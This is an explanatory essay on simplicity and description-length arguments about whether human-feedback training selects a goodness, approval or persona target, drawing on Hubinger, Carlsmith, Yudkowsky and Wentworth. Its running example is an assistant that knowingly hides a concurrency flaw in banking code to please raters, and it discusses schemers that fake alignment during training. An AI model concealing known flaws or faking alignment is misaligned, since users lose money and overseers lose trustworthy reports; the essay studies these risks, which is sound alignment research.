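# Simplicity and description-length arguments about which target human-feedback training selects

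## The claim that training picks the simplest target, and how simplicity is counted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, by training it further on judgments of its answers. Those judgments don't determine what the finished assistant aims at, because quite different aims can produce the same answers throughout training. According to simplicity arguments, or description-length arguments, training will select whichever of these aims takes the fewest bits to specify.

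People have drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of reasoning. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, used it in arguing that machine learning will by default produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. But according to Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models will fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Hubinger is more hopeful about models trained only on prediction, partly because predicting the next word is a simple goal.

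### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Training starts with pre-training, in which the network processes a very large collection of documents and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to predict what comes next. Predicting well requires a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, the network needs the algorithm for multi-digit multiplication. To continue a story about two colleagues after the same job, it needs some model of what each of them wants. The network's world model is what it has learned about the world, people and language by the end of pre-training.

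Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers feed the network conversations between a user and an assistant, and adjust the parameters to bring the assistant's replies closer to what they want. Much of the signal comes from raters, either people or models standing in for them, who judge replies. People are slow and expensive, so developers commonly train a second network, the reward model, on human comparisons to predict which of two replies a rater would prefer. The reward model can then score far more replies than people could read. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that improves the score.

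The score attaches to the reply. Whatever inside the network produced the reply gets reinforced along with it, and several different things might have.

### One flaw, three targets

Suppose a user asks for a program that moves money between accounts, and the assistant writes one. The rater runs the tests, reads the code line by line and finds nothing wrong. But when two transfers from one account arrive at the same instant, both can go through on a balance that covers only one. The rater's tests miss this flaw because they send transfers one at a time. The model knows of the flaw, at least in the sense that it names it when given the same code in a separate conversation and asked what could go wrong. A repair would make the program longer and slower, and this rater would see a warning as hedging about a problem nobody can reproduce, so either would lower the score slightly.

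What the assistant does now depends on its target, which is what its behaviour in effect aims at. With the goodness target, it aims to do what is good by a broad human concept of goodness, so it fixes the flaw that could lose people money, or at least reports it. With the approval target, it aims to do whatever the raters would score highly, even where they are mistaken, so it hands over the code without mentioning the flaw.

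The persona target is to do what a certain kind of assistant character, learned from text, would do, and it is harder to tell what this target requires. A conscientious engineer from good technical writing would mention the fault, but a character closer to the average programmer might not. Hubinger describes models that reproduce a bug they have repeatedly seen people make, even though in some sense they know how to write the function correctly. Marks and colleagues treat each training episode as evidence about the character, so a reply makes the characters who would have given it more likely and the rest less likely. On their account, training a model to slip vulnerabilities into code favours malicious, subversive or sarcastic characters. Rewarding an honest-looking program with an invisible fault is more ambiguous evidence, because a careless character, a deceitful one or a competent one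 who missed the problem would all have written it.

Ordinary ratings barely distinguish between these targets. A model pursuing any of the three would fix a flaw that the rater can see, and no model can deliberately address a flaw it is unaware of. The targets lead to different behaviour only when the model knows of a flaw that the rater cannot detect, and admitting it changes the score. Most requests for a recipe or a sorting function don't meet those conditions. The difference between the targets can still matter a great deal after deployment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) makes the general point that nearly identical behaviour in training can go with radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

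Hubinger borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a business and has to choose a manager. The candidates are saints, who want to help, sycophants, who want to please the child, and schemers, who want the business for their own purposes. Saints correspond roughly to the goodness target and sycophants to the approval target. Much of the literature on simplicity is about schemers, but the same arithmetic applies to any set of candidates that look alike in training.

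### The argument as a formula

Write T for a target, D for the ratings given in training, and L(T) for the description length of the target, the number of bits needed to specify it in some stated code. The argument then amounts to this:

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T)

The left side is the probability that training ends with target T. The factor 2^(−L(T)) is a simplicity prior, a rule that gives shorter descriptions higher probability before any data come in. It goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on prediction. The same factor appears when someone feeds random bits to a computer, since the chance that the first L bits form a particular L-bit program is 2^(−L). The last factor is the likelihood, which measures how well the target predicts the ratings. One standard way to compute it is to give every reply a score s under each target and set the probability that a rater prefers reply a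 to reply b at 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(a) − s(b)))). Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed preferences gives P(D | T).

For two targets A and B, taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

log₂ odds of A over B = L(B) − L(A) + log₂ [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

When two targets fit the data equally well, the last term is zero, and each bit by which one description is shorter doubles the odds in that target's favor. A ten-bit difference gives odds of 1,024 to 1. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states this rule for scientific theories: if two theories give the data equal likelihood, the one with the shorter description is exponentially more probable.

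Using this formula to make a prediction about an assistant requires four premises. There must be a code that fixes what counts as a description. Each target must have a description length in that code. The targets must fit the ratings about equally well, or the likelihood may outweigh the prior. And the learner must follow the prior, so that SGD ends up with each target about as often as the formula predicts.

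Exact ties in fit occur in language modelling. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024) points out that models of the usual kind, which predict text word by word, can differ yet be indistinguishable by likelihood, even with infinite data, unless the data cover every possible sequence. Human ratings give only an approximate tie. In the banking example, the rater favours the silent reply, which counts for approval and against goodness as the target. The two targets fit about equally well only to the extent that such cases are rare in training or the difference in score is small.

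The learner premise is the one people most often assume outright. *How complex are myopic imitators* estimates how many bits various kinds of model would need, and assumes that simplicity is the only factor in which program training finds, though it grants that the path of training might matter a lot in reality. Hubinger treats this as an open question but leans slightly towards low path dependence, where training finds the simplest model that fits the data whatever route it takes. Under high path dependence, the starting point and the order of updates can decide the result. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* keeps the Bayesian outline but leaves the form of the prior open. In its account, whether a pattern of thought survives training depends on how far it leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and on "implicit priors". Carlsmith does not assume that SGD picks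 models in proportion to their simplicity.

Carlsmith also raises a difficulty specific to targets. If networks favour simple functions, and this helps them because real-world patterns tend to be simple, that explains a bias towards simple beliefs, which can be true or false. But unless some form of moral realism holds, there is no true goal for a simple goal to match, so the bias would have to carry over from beliefs to goals. It may well do so, but evidence about how networks fit data does not establish that it does.

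### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of machine

The usual way to make "number of bits needed" exact is Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. Fix a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

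A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity near a million bits because no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print it. To apply the idea to a target, we imagine a program that takes a situation as input and returns what the target recommends.

The subscript U is a problem because a program's length depends on the machine it runs on. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares two short Python programs, one that prints zeros forever and one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. The second is longer because it needs a counter. On a machine whose primitive operations already included "ten zeros, then ones", the second program would be shorter, and after ten zeros a learner on that machine would predict a one. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher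 Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to things observed so far if they are green and to the rest if they are blue. All the emeralds anyone has examined fit "green" and "grue" equally well, and which predicate is simpler depends on which words the language starts with. Neth argues that the theory itself gives no reason to prefer the natural machine.

The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) prove in a few lines in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*. The proof numbers all the programming languages and builds a machine U that, given e zeros, a one and then a program p, runs p in language number e. If A is that language, any program in A runs on U with e + 1 extra bits, so K_U(x) is at most K_A(x) + e + 1 for every string x. The extra bits amount to an interpreter, and their number does not depend on x. The complexities measured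 by two universal machines therefore differ by at most some constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic information theory*, conclude that the choice of language does not really matter.

For long strings, the choice of machine matters little. Kolmogorov guessed in 1965 that reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would leave the complexity of *War and Peace* almost well defined. But the difference in complexity between two training targets may be far smaller than the complexity of a novel. Carlsmith estimates that even a model with 2^50 concepts needs on average no more than 50 bits to specify one of them. If two reasonable machines can differ by 200 bits, the invariance theorem doesn't settle which target has the shorter description. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, writes that for one given sequence, the difference between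 the complexities on two machines "can be literally anything". *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports a related result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any policy in any environment counts as optimal given a suitable choice of machine.

Prior knowledge makes the choice of machine matter less. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, observe that this choice matters mainly for short sequences, and that putting a large body of knowledge before the data largely solves the problem. A pre-trained network has such a body of knowledge. Its world model already covers Python and LISP, so translating between them should take a few words instead of a whole interpreter. But if two targets give every rating the same probability, their likelihoods cancel in the odds formula however many ratings there are, and the odds remain those set by the code.

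Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Anyone can establish an upper bound on a target's complexity by writing a program for it, but no algorithm gives useful lower bounds in general. Showing that approval is simpler than goodness requires a lower bound for goodness, a guarantee that it has no short description that people have missed. In practice, people compare the shortest descriptions they can think of.

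### Code length, parameters and mere probability

Carlsmith complains that discussions of the topic are vague about which simplicity they mean, and he separates three notions.

Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity". It is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, and like Kolmogorov complexity it depends on the choice of machine or language.

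"Parameter simplicity" is a matter of how few parameters a network uses to carry out an algorithm. It is harder to measure precisely than program length, but it doesn't depend on someone's choice of programming language. There is also a reason training might favour it, because parameters that one job does not need are free for other jobs, which should raise the score. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to think that simplicity matters in training at all. An algorithm can be simple by one measure and not the other. Long multiplication takes a few lines of Python but is awkward for a network. Recognising sarcasm would take an unmanageable amount of Python, yet a language model may do it mostly with parameters it already uses for other things.

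He labels the remaining notion "trivial simplicity" and thinks it confuses the discussion. Here "simple" just means "probable beforehand". If a thousand townspeople are equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because it covers more suspects. The confusion is easy to make because any probability distribution defines a code in which likelier things get shorter names, with L(T) = −log₂ P(T). Substituting this length into the simplicity prior, 2^(−L(T)), gives back P(T), leaving only Bayes' rule and no information about which target is likely. Sterkenburg similarly observes that every predictor favours simplicity under some measure of description length, so saying that a learning method favours simplicity is informative only once somebody has specified the measure on other grounds.

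Writers also use "simple" in other senses. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls some motivations simple because each is a single goal that applies in every context. This sense concerns the range of situations a goal covers, so a goal could be simple in this way and still take a great many bits to define.

### Cost from scratch and cost given a world model

Even with the code fixed, a target's description length depends on what the learner already has. Kolmogorov defined the conditional complexity K(x | y) as the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If W is the learner's world model, K(T | W) is the added description length of target T, or the number of bits needed to specify T given W.

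Simplicity arguments about assistants normally compare the complexity of different goals while holding the rest of the model fixed. In Hubinger's toy analysis, a model's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its world model, its procedure for choosing actions and its goal. Only the goal varies, so the other two terms cancel in every comparison. Holding the world model fixed is reasonable, since an assistant that scores well has to understand code, raters and honesty whatever its goal is. Holding the procedure fixed is less safe, because a target that calls for extra reasoning at every step may need extra machinery. Carlsmith also doubts that a real network stores its goal separately from everything else.

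Cost from scratch and added cost can rank the same targets in different orders. The figures below are invented.

| Target | Bits from scratch | Bits added, given the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | 900,000 | 14 |
| Approval | 600,000 | 22 |
| Persona | 700,000 | 10 |

When description length is counted from scratch, approval has the shortest description by 100,000 bits, and no realistic set of ratings would overturn that lead. When it is counted given the world model, approval has the longest description. In that case, if the targets fit the ratings equally well, the persona target is favoured over goodness by 2^4, or 16 to 1, and over approval by 2^12, or 4,096 to 1. These numbers are invented, and different ones could change the order.

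The order can change because a concept's content, which is what it takes to define it, differs from its address, which is what it takes to refer to it. "Mother" would take pages to define to someone who knew nothing about animals, but English has one short word for it because people need it constantly. "A whole number with exactly seven prime factors" takes one line to define, but it has no word of its own, so people have to spell it out. In the table, goodness has a large content and a short address. The approval target is a compound, something like "the score these raters would give this reply", and the invented figures include extra length for combining its parts. Whether the same is true in real networks depends on the pointer, the part of a model that makes an already learned concept guide behaviour.

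A target's description length, counted from scratch, still matters when the network's world model is limited. A small network without a concept of honesty has to form one during post-training before that concept can guide anything, so the description length must include the content of the concept.

### When "simple" changes its meaning midway

On a quick reading, it sounds plausible that human-feedback training will produce a model that aims at the rater's click. The argument is that neural networks prefer simple functions, and that a click on the better of two replies is a much simpler target than human goodness, which centuries of moral philosophy have shown to be enormously complicated.

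The opening claim rests on experiments such as one by Chris Mingard and colleagues, which Sterkenburg discusses, where "simple" meant that a standard compression method could shrink a table of a network's outputs. The remark about moral philosophy concerns how long a description of goodness would be from scratch. The remark about clicks describes the physical act and leaves out the judgment behind it, which a model would have to predict. The conclusion is about added description length, which none of the earlier sentences addressed, so each could be true in its own sense without supporting the conclusion.

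People make the same slip in real discussions. In the exchange *We will select for "explicit search processes with simple objectives"*, one participant called the models that training selects "short", then explained that this could mean 500 gigabytes and conceded that the wording was sloppy. They meant that a network may memorise its training data, but that training penalises any detail beyond that. Someone else replied that gradient descent finds functions of low norm, which measures a function's size rather than the length of its description, so the two had been using one word for different quantities.

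A subtler mistake is to confuse how simple one goal is with how many goals there are of a given kind. Carlsmith suspects that some people who call schemers' goals simple mean that there are many such goals, so training can easily find one. That is a counting argument, and it would hold even if every one of those goals were complex. "Approval is simple" is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean that approval has a short description or that many different internal arrangements would all pursue approval.

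A reader can test a simplicity argument by replacing each use of "simple" with a number of bits, in a specified code and given a specified amount of prior knowledge. If the argument no longer follows, it relied on the word's vagueness. A gap of thousands or millions of bits between targets usually means that the count includes the content of a concept, which is a mistake if the argument also assumes a model that already has that concept. If the only basis for estimating a target's length is that training tends to produce it, "simple" has come to mean "probable", and the argument is circular.

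## Estimating the cost of aiming a model at human goodness

Specifying human goodness from scratch may well take a very long description. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, has made the best-known case for this. His *Complexity of value* (2016) considers an AI that has to do right without observing humans any further, so its makers must build in everything it needs beforehand. Its preferences would then have to have high Kolmogorov complexity.

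Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, such as life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These don't seem to reduce to one another. An AI that wanted only happiness might give people a little more freedom if this made them happier, but with enough power it would prefer a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness. Patching the goal doesn't help much either. Yudkowsky imagines someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. Each correction adds a fact that the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

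There could still be a short formula that nobody has found. Yudkowsky's general reason for doubting this is that short strings are so much rarer than long ones that almost no 1,000-byte string has a description even ten bytes shorter. That holds for strings picked at random, but evolution and culture produced human values, and a short program can set off a long process. Yudkowsky allows for a machine with perhaps 100 states that reruns whole evolutionary histories until a species like ours turns up. He excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. So his claim is about descriptions that a developer could use, whereas Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time.

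Yudkowsky also holds that value is fragile. His earlier essay *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it spends the rest of time replaying a single optimised experience. If an exact specification takes 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. He thinks there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. His examples involve an AI with the power to remake the future, and a coding assistant that ignored boredom would do far less damage. Still, fragility limits how many bits a learner can save by settling for an approximation.

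The 1,000-byte figure is only illustrative, but it suggests what a learner starting from nothing would face. A rival goal with a ten-byte description would start with a 7,920-bit advantage. If the rival predicted the ratings as well as goodness did, the simplicity prior would make it practically certain to be selected. If the rival predicted no better than chance while goodness predicted every rating perfectly, goodness would make up the difference after 7,920 comparisons, which is fewer than developers commonly collect.

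Before post-training, a language model has already processed an enormous amount of writing about what is good, fair, cruel or wise, which is the kind of data that Yudkowsky's premise excludes. His claim supports the view that specifying human goodness from scratch takes a long description, but it doesn't establish how much more description a pretrained model would need.

### Natural abstractions and a simple embedding

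John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that the added description length could be small. He begins with an extreme predictor that simulates every molecule in a group of humans. The simulation contains all the information about their values, but using those values as a goal would still require specifying which pattern among the molecules they are. Wentworth calls this specification the embedding. Any good enough predictor of a world with humans in it has their values embedded somewhere, so the hard part is identifying them.

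The same goes for trees, and there is evidence for it. A molecular simulation of a forest has no part that stands for "tree", but neural networks trained only to predict often do, such as a single neuron or a direction in the space of activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs). Since this happens across many architectures and datasets, Wentworth looks for the cause in the world itself. Most information about a tree, such as the exact positions of its molecules, makes no difference to anything far away, because noise wipes it out. Only a short summary remains, and a system with limited capacity predicts better by using it. He calls this summary a natural abstraction.

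In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same abstractions, humans mostly use these abstractions, and the abstractions come mostly from information that stays relevant at a distance. For example, a water bottle has an astronomical number of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation. He also argues that because there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies need only one or two, so he concludes that they must already have a short list of candidate concepts to choose from.

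Wentworth grants that human values are a pile of heuristics that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, but he notes that trees are just as messy biologically and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He treats values as a component of the abstraction "human", much as a branching pattern is a component of "tree". On this basis, he estimates about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of human values.

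Developers would then train the system on data about what people want, and the easiest way for it to score well might be to use the model of human values it already has. Assuming a simple embedding, Wentworth gives this step a 10 to 20% chance, partly because the data would have to be good enough to suggest human values but too noisy to reveal how people collected it. Multiplying this by the chance of a simple embedding gives 7 to 14%. He puts the whole path at about 10% in the short term and maybe half that in the long term. He therefore thinks human values probably have a simple embedding, but expects that training won't lead the system to use it.

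Wentworth has since become more confident, at 85% or above, that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but less sure that human values themselves are. For example, people care about liberty and safety, but how to trade one against the other is a matter of values. His main reason for doubt is that cultures differ widely on such questions. If he is right to doubt this, a model may have short addresses for liberty, safety and the rest, but still need more bits to specify how to weigh them.

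Yudkowsky's doubts go further. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) argues that if natural abstraction failed, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal language would be very long, and training would need great precision to instil it. Wentworth puts the probability of that failure at 10 to 20%. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky expects AIs to share our concepts for the purely predictive side of nature, such as electrons, but to differ from us on concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. For instance, "easy to understand" refers to effort, and an AI may have nothing like effort. He counts human values among these "heavily reflective concepts". Another commenter replied that any system that predicts people well will need these concepts, because people act on them, much as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps in predicting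 students' errors.

That answer is especially plausible for language models. People constantly write about what they find easy, painful or worth doing, so concepts that depend on how humans work are part of a text predictor's environment. It may be less plausible for future systems that learn mostly from their own actions. But Yudkowsky suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether training can reliably point an AI in any intended direction, even when a short translation exists.

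### Pointers and the goal slot

In Hubinger's toy analysis in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, models differ only in what is stored as their goal. Writing out human goodness in full would repeat content already in the world model, whereas a pointer to that content needs only enough description to locate it. Hubinger uses an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which God looks for people who will follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already has God's values, while Martin Luther cares about the Bible and studies it to find out what to do.

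Hubinger expects training to reach pointers more easily than written-out goals. Early on, a network learns rough stand-ins for what training rewards. Its world model improves faster than these stand-ins, until a pointer to the world model's representation of the task scores better, and SGD gradually shifts to using it.

He doesn't think the pointer is short, though. A duckling that has to follow its mother can use the short rule "follow the first thing you see", but this fails if a human raised it. A more accurate rule needs more facts. An assistant's pointer could likewise point to what the user says, what the head of the company says or whatever score the computer records, and these would lead to the same reply most of the time. Having many possible pointers to goodness also reduces the effective description length somewhat. If 2^k descriptions of equal length all point to goodness, together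 they are as probable as a single description k bits shorter.

### Carlsmith's two estimates

Carlsmith makes two rough estimates of the extra parameters needed, one for storing a concept such as honesty and one for pointing at it. For storage, he supposes that a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters on average. Replacing a million-parameter concept of honesty with a goal that needs only one parameter would save 999,999 parameters, about one millionth of the model.

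The million is an average, so if some concepts are smaller, others must be larger. Goodness draws on honesty, fairness and care, so it could easily be one of the larger ones. Concepts also share parameters, which makes the size of any one of them unclear. But Carlsmith's more important point is that a model that scores well needs a concept of honesty whatever its goal, so a rival target would not save the space that concept takes up.

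A model with 2^50 concepts can give each one its own 50-bit string, so the estimate for pointing to a concept is an average of 50 bits. If the string for the intended goal is about average length and each bit takes one parameter, aiming the model at that goal instead of the simplest possible one needs at most 50 extra parameters, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

Whether 50 bits is a small number depends on why simplicity matters in training. If it matters because training can use spare parameters for something else, 50 parameters are negligible, since freeing them would hardly change the score. But under the literal simplicity prior, a target that is 50 bits simpler is favored by about a quadrillion to one. The estimate is therefore reassuring only if SGD doesn't follow that prior.

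The 50-bit figure also overstates the gap between two ordinary concepts, because it measures the gap between a concept and the goal with the shortest possible description. If every concept has a 50-bit address, the gap between any two is zero. If frequently used concepts get shorter addresses, a concept that accounts for a thousandth of all uses needs about 10 bits and one that accounts for a millionth needs about 20, so the gap is about 10 bits.

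Even if concepts that take more parameters to store also take more bits to point at, as a defender of the original worry could argue, the difference in bits can be small. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. He imagines a database that lists concepts from smallest to largest, with pleasure, at 23 parameters, as entry 15 and wabi-sabi, at 10,000 parameters, as entry 125,355. In binary, these entry numbers take 4 and 17 bits, so a difference of almost 10,000 parameters in storage becomes a difference of 13 bits in the address. Carlsmith also questions why storage size should determine the order. If concepts were ordered by frequency of use, "good" would be near the front, because people use the word all the time and it comes up often in assistant training.

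The view that training selects the easiest goal to point at has a related difficulty. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest goal, a network trained to collect gold coins should end up pursuing hydrogen, which had no part in its training. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe. One could reply that relevance to training makes a concept easier to point at, but this would also apply to the goal that developers intended.

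He also doubts that models have a goal slot, which the whole calculation assumes. SGD may instead make a concept guide behaviour by reusing the parameters that represent it, which would leave no separate pointer to measure. Aiming a model at goodness could then take fewer extra parameters, since many of the connections would already exist. But it could also take more. A slot affects everything a model does, so it only has to be filled once. Without one, honesty might need separate connections to influence medical advice, code reviews and condolence letters, and training would have to build each of them. A model might then aim at goodness in the kinds of conversation that training covered and at something else in the rest.

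### Why behaviour and simplicity do not determine preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a theorem that seems to count against the view that a goodness target has a short description. They assume an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, and ask whether the observer can learn what the person wants from the shortest explanation of that behaviour. The behaviour is a policy, π. An explanation consists of a reward function R, which scores actions, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

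Take the rater who would mark down a warning about the flaw in the banking code. Every row below explains this rater's behaviour perfectly.

| How the rater chooses | What the rater wants | What the description needs besides the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Acts the same way whatever the reward | Nothing | A few lines of code |
| Takes the most rewarding action | To do exactly what the rater does | A few lines of code |
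| Takes the least rewarding action | To avoid doing what the rater does | A few lines of code |
| Looks for working code, with certain blind spots | Working code | A full account of the blind spots |
| The same, with the sign of the reward reversed | Failing code | The same account and a minus sign |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the explanations in the top three rows degenerate, and show that they are among the shortest. Any fitting pair contains the policy, since a short program can apply p to R and get π. The shortest pair therefore can't be much shorter than π itself. Building a degenerate pair from π also takes little code. For the planner that ignores rewards, one writes down π and adds an instruction to output it whatever the reward function is. If p_π is this planner and 0 is the reward function that is zero everywhere, then for every fitting pair (p, R),

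K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant in any language that can express these basic operations briefly. The bottom row uses a similar trick. Define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so someone who wants working code and has blind spots behaves exactly like someone who wants failing code and is reliably bad at getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it includes many judgments that the behaviour does not settle. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to quantify every such bias. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what is rational. An observer therefore needs what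 Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply.

A pre-trained model has processed many statements that someone made a mistake, gave in to temptation or really wanted something else. These statements express assumptions about which actions reflect what people want, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments often agree. A network that predicts them well has learned how people separate wants from errors. Given that knowledge, the sensible explanation of human behavior need not be long. Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture about its length when described from scratch therefore does not carry over to the description length it adds to a pre-trained model.

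The theorem also holds when every length is measured given the world model, because turning the sensible explanation into a degenerate one still takes only a few lines. The world model can make the sensible explanation as short as the degenerate ones, but it can't make it shorter than them by more than the constant c.

The goodness target, "do what people call good", has nearly the same added description length as "do what people call bad", so the ratings have to decide between them. A few ratings are enough because the two targets recommend opposite replies. Later training can reverse the result, as in emergent misalignment, where narrow training on harmful examples makes a model broadly malicious. Ratings help much less in ruling out the explanation that everything the rater does is what the rater wants. That explanation treats the missed flaw in the banking code as a preference, which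 makes it resemble the approval target.

### Which concept of goodness the pointer reaches

"Human goodness" could mean what people say is good when asked, or what they would endorse if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Yudkowsky's meaning is closer to the second. Both meanings favour a warning about the banking flaw, but they differ wherever common opinion is mistaken.

This ambiguity affects how reassuring capable models should be. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) discusses whether GPT-4, which follows directions and keeps within moral constraints fairly well, should lead Yudkowsky and his colleagues to think alignment is easier than they had expected. Barnett stresses that he is not claiming they predicted AIs would fail to understand human values. A model's understanding of human values evidently shortens the description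 needed to specify the everyday concept, since a few English words are now enough to invoke it. The phrase for the idealised concept is just as short, but the training text contains no record of what people would conclude after ideal reflection, and different ways of idealising people could give different answers.

Recent experiments have looked for the everyday concept of goodness inside language models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses moral foundations theory, which divides human moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness and loyalty. In the models it examines, these categories correspond to separate directions in the activations. The directions form during pre-training and match human labels, and pushing the activations along them shifts the models' answers to moral questions.

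In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared such directions in models that had only been pre-trained. The direction for each of six moral foundations came from training a simple classifier to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.26 between the moral directions and 0.013 within a matched set of non-moral concepts, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. So the foundations share a component but remain distinct. Reblitz-Richardson also tested dilemmas, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The direction for a dilemma partly combined those of the two conflicting foundations, but most of it was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent the tension rather than a verdict.

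If so, these models may have no single representation of the right thing to do, all things considered, and a pointer to goodness would need extra bits to specify how to settle conflicts. But the evidence is indirect. The classifiers separated moral sentences from neutral ones rather than good conduct from bad, so the shared component may only indicate that a sentence is about morality. Each classifier also had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences.

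Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied how 14 open-weight models reach moral verdicts. They gave the models pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and had them complete "is morally". They then looked for attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, whose output changes the answer when copied from one phrase to the other. On 400 scenarios from a standard ethics test, removing the ten most important heads reduced the gap between verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

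But those heads were not specifically moral. They carried about the same share of the effect for judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence as for moral judgments, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. In these models, then, the easiest target to specify may be a general sense of better and worse that covers thefts, rude remarks and ugly murals. Restricting it to moral goodness would take more bits. The models have the information needed to make that restriction, since they identified the standard that human annotators had assigned to a case 81 to 92% of the time. But this information contributes little to their verdicts. Removing the direction that carries it weakened moral preferences by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models Liga and colleagues tested this way.

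They also found that many internal features that look moral respond mostly to the word "morally". This casts some doubt on earlier work that lacked such controls. In a 2025 study that they discuss, Schacht and Lanquillon classed neurons as moral if their activity differed between moral and immoral statements, and used only neutral statements as a comparison. If training connected a model's behaviour to a feature that detects the word, the model would not be aiming at goodness.

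None of these experiments measures a description length, and a direction in the activations can take many bits to specify. In a layer with 2,048 activations, writing out a direction at eight bits per number takes 16,384 bits. The description is short only if the network already uses the direction as one of its own features. Choosing among 100,000 such features would take 17 bits. Liga and colleagues found the general evaluation heads both before and after instruction tuning, which suggests that post-training could build on evaluations the model already makes. But a model could complete "hiding a known flaw from a customer is morally" with "wrong" and still hand over the banking code without mentioning the flaw.

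## Estimating the cost of predicting the raters as models grow more capable

Suppose the user asks the assistant whether the banking code is correct. An honest assistant answers that two simultaneous transfers can overdraw the account. An assistant that predicts and repeats the rater's answer says the code is fine, because this rater tested it and found nothing wrong. The two assistants agree whenever the rater knows the right answer.

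In 2021 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, compared how many bits a model might need to answer questions honestly with how many it might need to predict people's answers. He estimated that predicting people would take fewer. Honest answering is only part of the goodness target, and predicting people's answers is only part of predicting what they would score highly. But the comparison concerns the situation in which goodness and approval differ, where the model has information that the rater lacks.

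### Honest answers and predicted answers

Christiano imagines a model that processes several days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. To produce the training data, people watch the later footage and write down the answers. A model that predicts events well may predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, and Christiano worries that its answers could still conceal this.

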